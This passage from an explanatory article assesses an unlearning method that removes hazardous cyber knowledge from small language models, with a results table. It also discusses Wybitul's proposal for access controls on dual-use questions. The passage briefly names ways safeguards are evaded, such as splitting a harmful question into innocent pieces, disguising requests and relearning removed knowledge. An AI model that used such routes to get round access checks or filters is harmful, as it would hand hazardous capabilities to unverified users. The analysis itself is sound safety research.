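That figure comes from 100 benign questions and depends on how many are used. In the running record between layers, protecting 95 percent of the squared length took up 4 percent of the dimensions with 10 questions, 16 percent with 100 and 27 percent with 500. Protecting 99 percent with 500 questions took up 59 percent. A working scientist asks about far more than 500 things, so the space available for a narrow removal could be considerably smaller than 92 percent.

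Free dimensions also help little if the hazardous knowledge lies mostly in the protected directions. Suppose that 90 percent of the squared length of a hazardous activation falls within those directions. The part outside them then has a length of only √0.1, or about 0.32, of the total. An update restricted to that part must be about three times as large to have the same effect, and it can't act on the rest of the activation.

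#### What the method removed

The table shows results for the main version of the method, which trains a small add-on to the weights to make hazardous text less probable. The second column is the share of hazardous requests that the model answered instead of refusing. The third is its accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks, where guessing scores 25 percent.

| Model | Hazardous requests answered | Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
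|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

After the intervention, Qwen refused many more hazardous requests but could still pick out almost as many correct answers. Ronchetti acknowledges that the method mainly steered such models towards refusal and did not erase the facts. SmolLM almost never refused anything, before or after the intervention. Only Granite lost much hazardous knowledge, and its score on the general exam fell by twice as many points as its score on hazardous knowledge.

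All four models scored between 99.8 and 100 percent on the matched benign questions, but the test counts any response other than a refusal as accurate. Granite scored 99.8 percent even after losing 20 points on MMLU. These scores therefore can't establish whether the protection kept the benign answers correct.

The evidence that unlearning lasts is also thin. Qwen lost only about one percentage point of hazardous knowledge when it was trained with the projection, so it had little to regain, and it regained none in 100 steps of further training. A version trained without the projection regained half of what it had lost within 30 steps.

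These results do not settle whether imprecision is the main problem. In three of the models, benign knowledge may have survived only because hazardous knowledge did too. In Granite, the broad damage could come from real overlap or from a poor choice of layers. Ronchetti did not test RMU or NPO on the same questions, so it is unclear whether this method is more precise than either. A better experiment would stop each method after the same loss of hazardous knowledge, then grade the model's answers to the matched benign questions for correctness.

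### Controlling access instead

A company that can't remove a capability narrowly could keep it and limit who may use it. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher and someone who wants to misuse a virus might ask it in the same words, so neither unlearning nor a filter that reads only the text can treat them differently.

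Under the proposal, experts would sort sensitive subjects into categories by risk. Basic knowledge would stay open to everyone. For moderate risks, users would have to prove their identity, which existing services can check for less than two dollars per person. For high risks, they would need a professional qualification, such as a biosafety certificate. A classifier would check each answer as the model wrote it and block any the user was not entitled to see.

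This would also make it harder to split a harmful question into several innocent-looking ones and combine the answers. In such an attack, the user combines the pieces, whereas Barez and colleagues fear that the model might do so itself. Access control can prevent the attack only by restricting the pieces. Wybitul concedes that some dangerous knowledge may break down into pieces that are all indispensable for harmless work. Restricting them would then hinder that work, as unlearning would, except that legitimate users could get the pieces back by proving who they are.

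Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of queries. But it could affect a large share of the questions microbiologists ask.

Classifiers also make mistakes, and a determined user may be able to disguise a request. A verified user could misuse the knowledge or have their account stolen. Some countries don't issue the required certificates, so the system could shut out legitimate researchers there. Linking people's identities to their questions creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. Wybitul suggests privacy-preserving logs and manual approval for researchers who can't get a certificate, but has not tested any part of the system.

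Developers can combine removal with access control. The selective masking method of Shilov and colleagues can produce two models from one training run, because engineers can keep a copy from before they set the reserved weights to zero. Verified researchers could use that copy while everyone else used the reduced one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a database of dual-use information only when it is working for a trusted user. In both cases, removal could be less narrow because the people who most need the lost abilities could still use them.

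Barez and colleagues point out that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid them. Such a model could therefore write less secure software for ordinary users.

Access control also requires the developer to run the model itself. Once the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can run a copy without the identity checks, and the developer can't recall the copies. So the developer has to decide before release whether to leave the knowledge in for everyone or remove it for everyone, including vaccine researchers.
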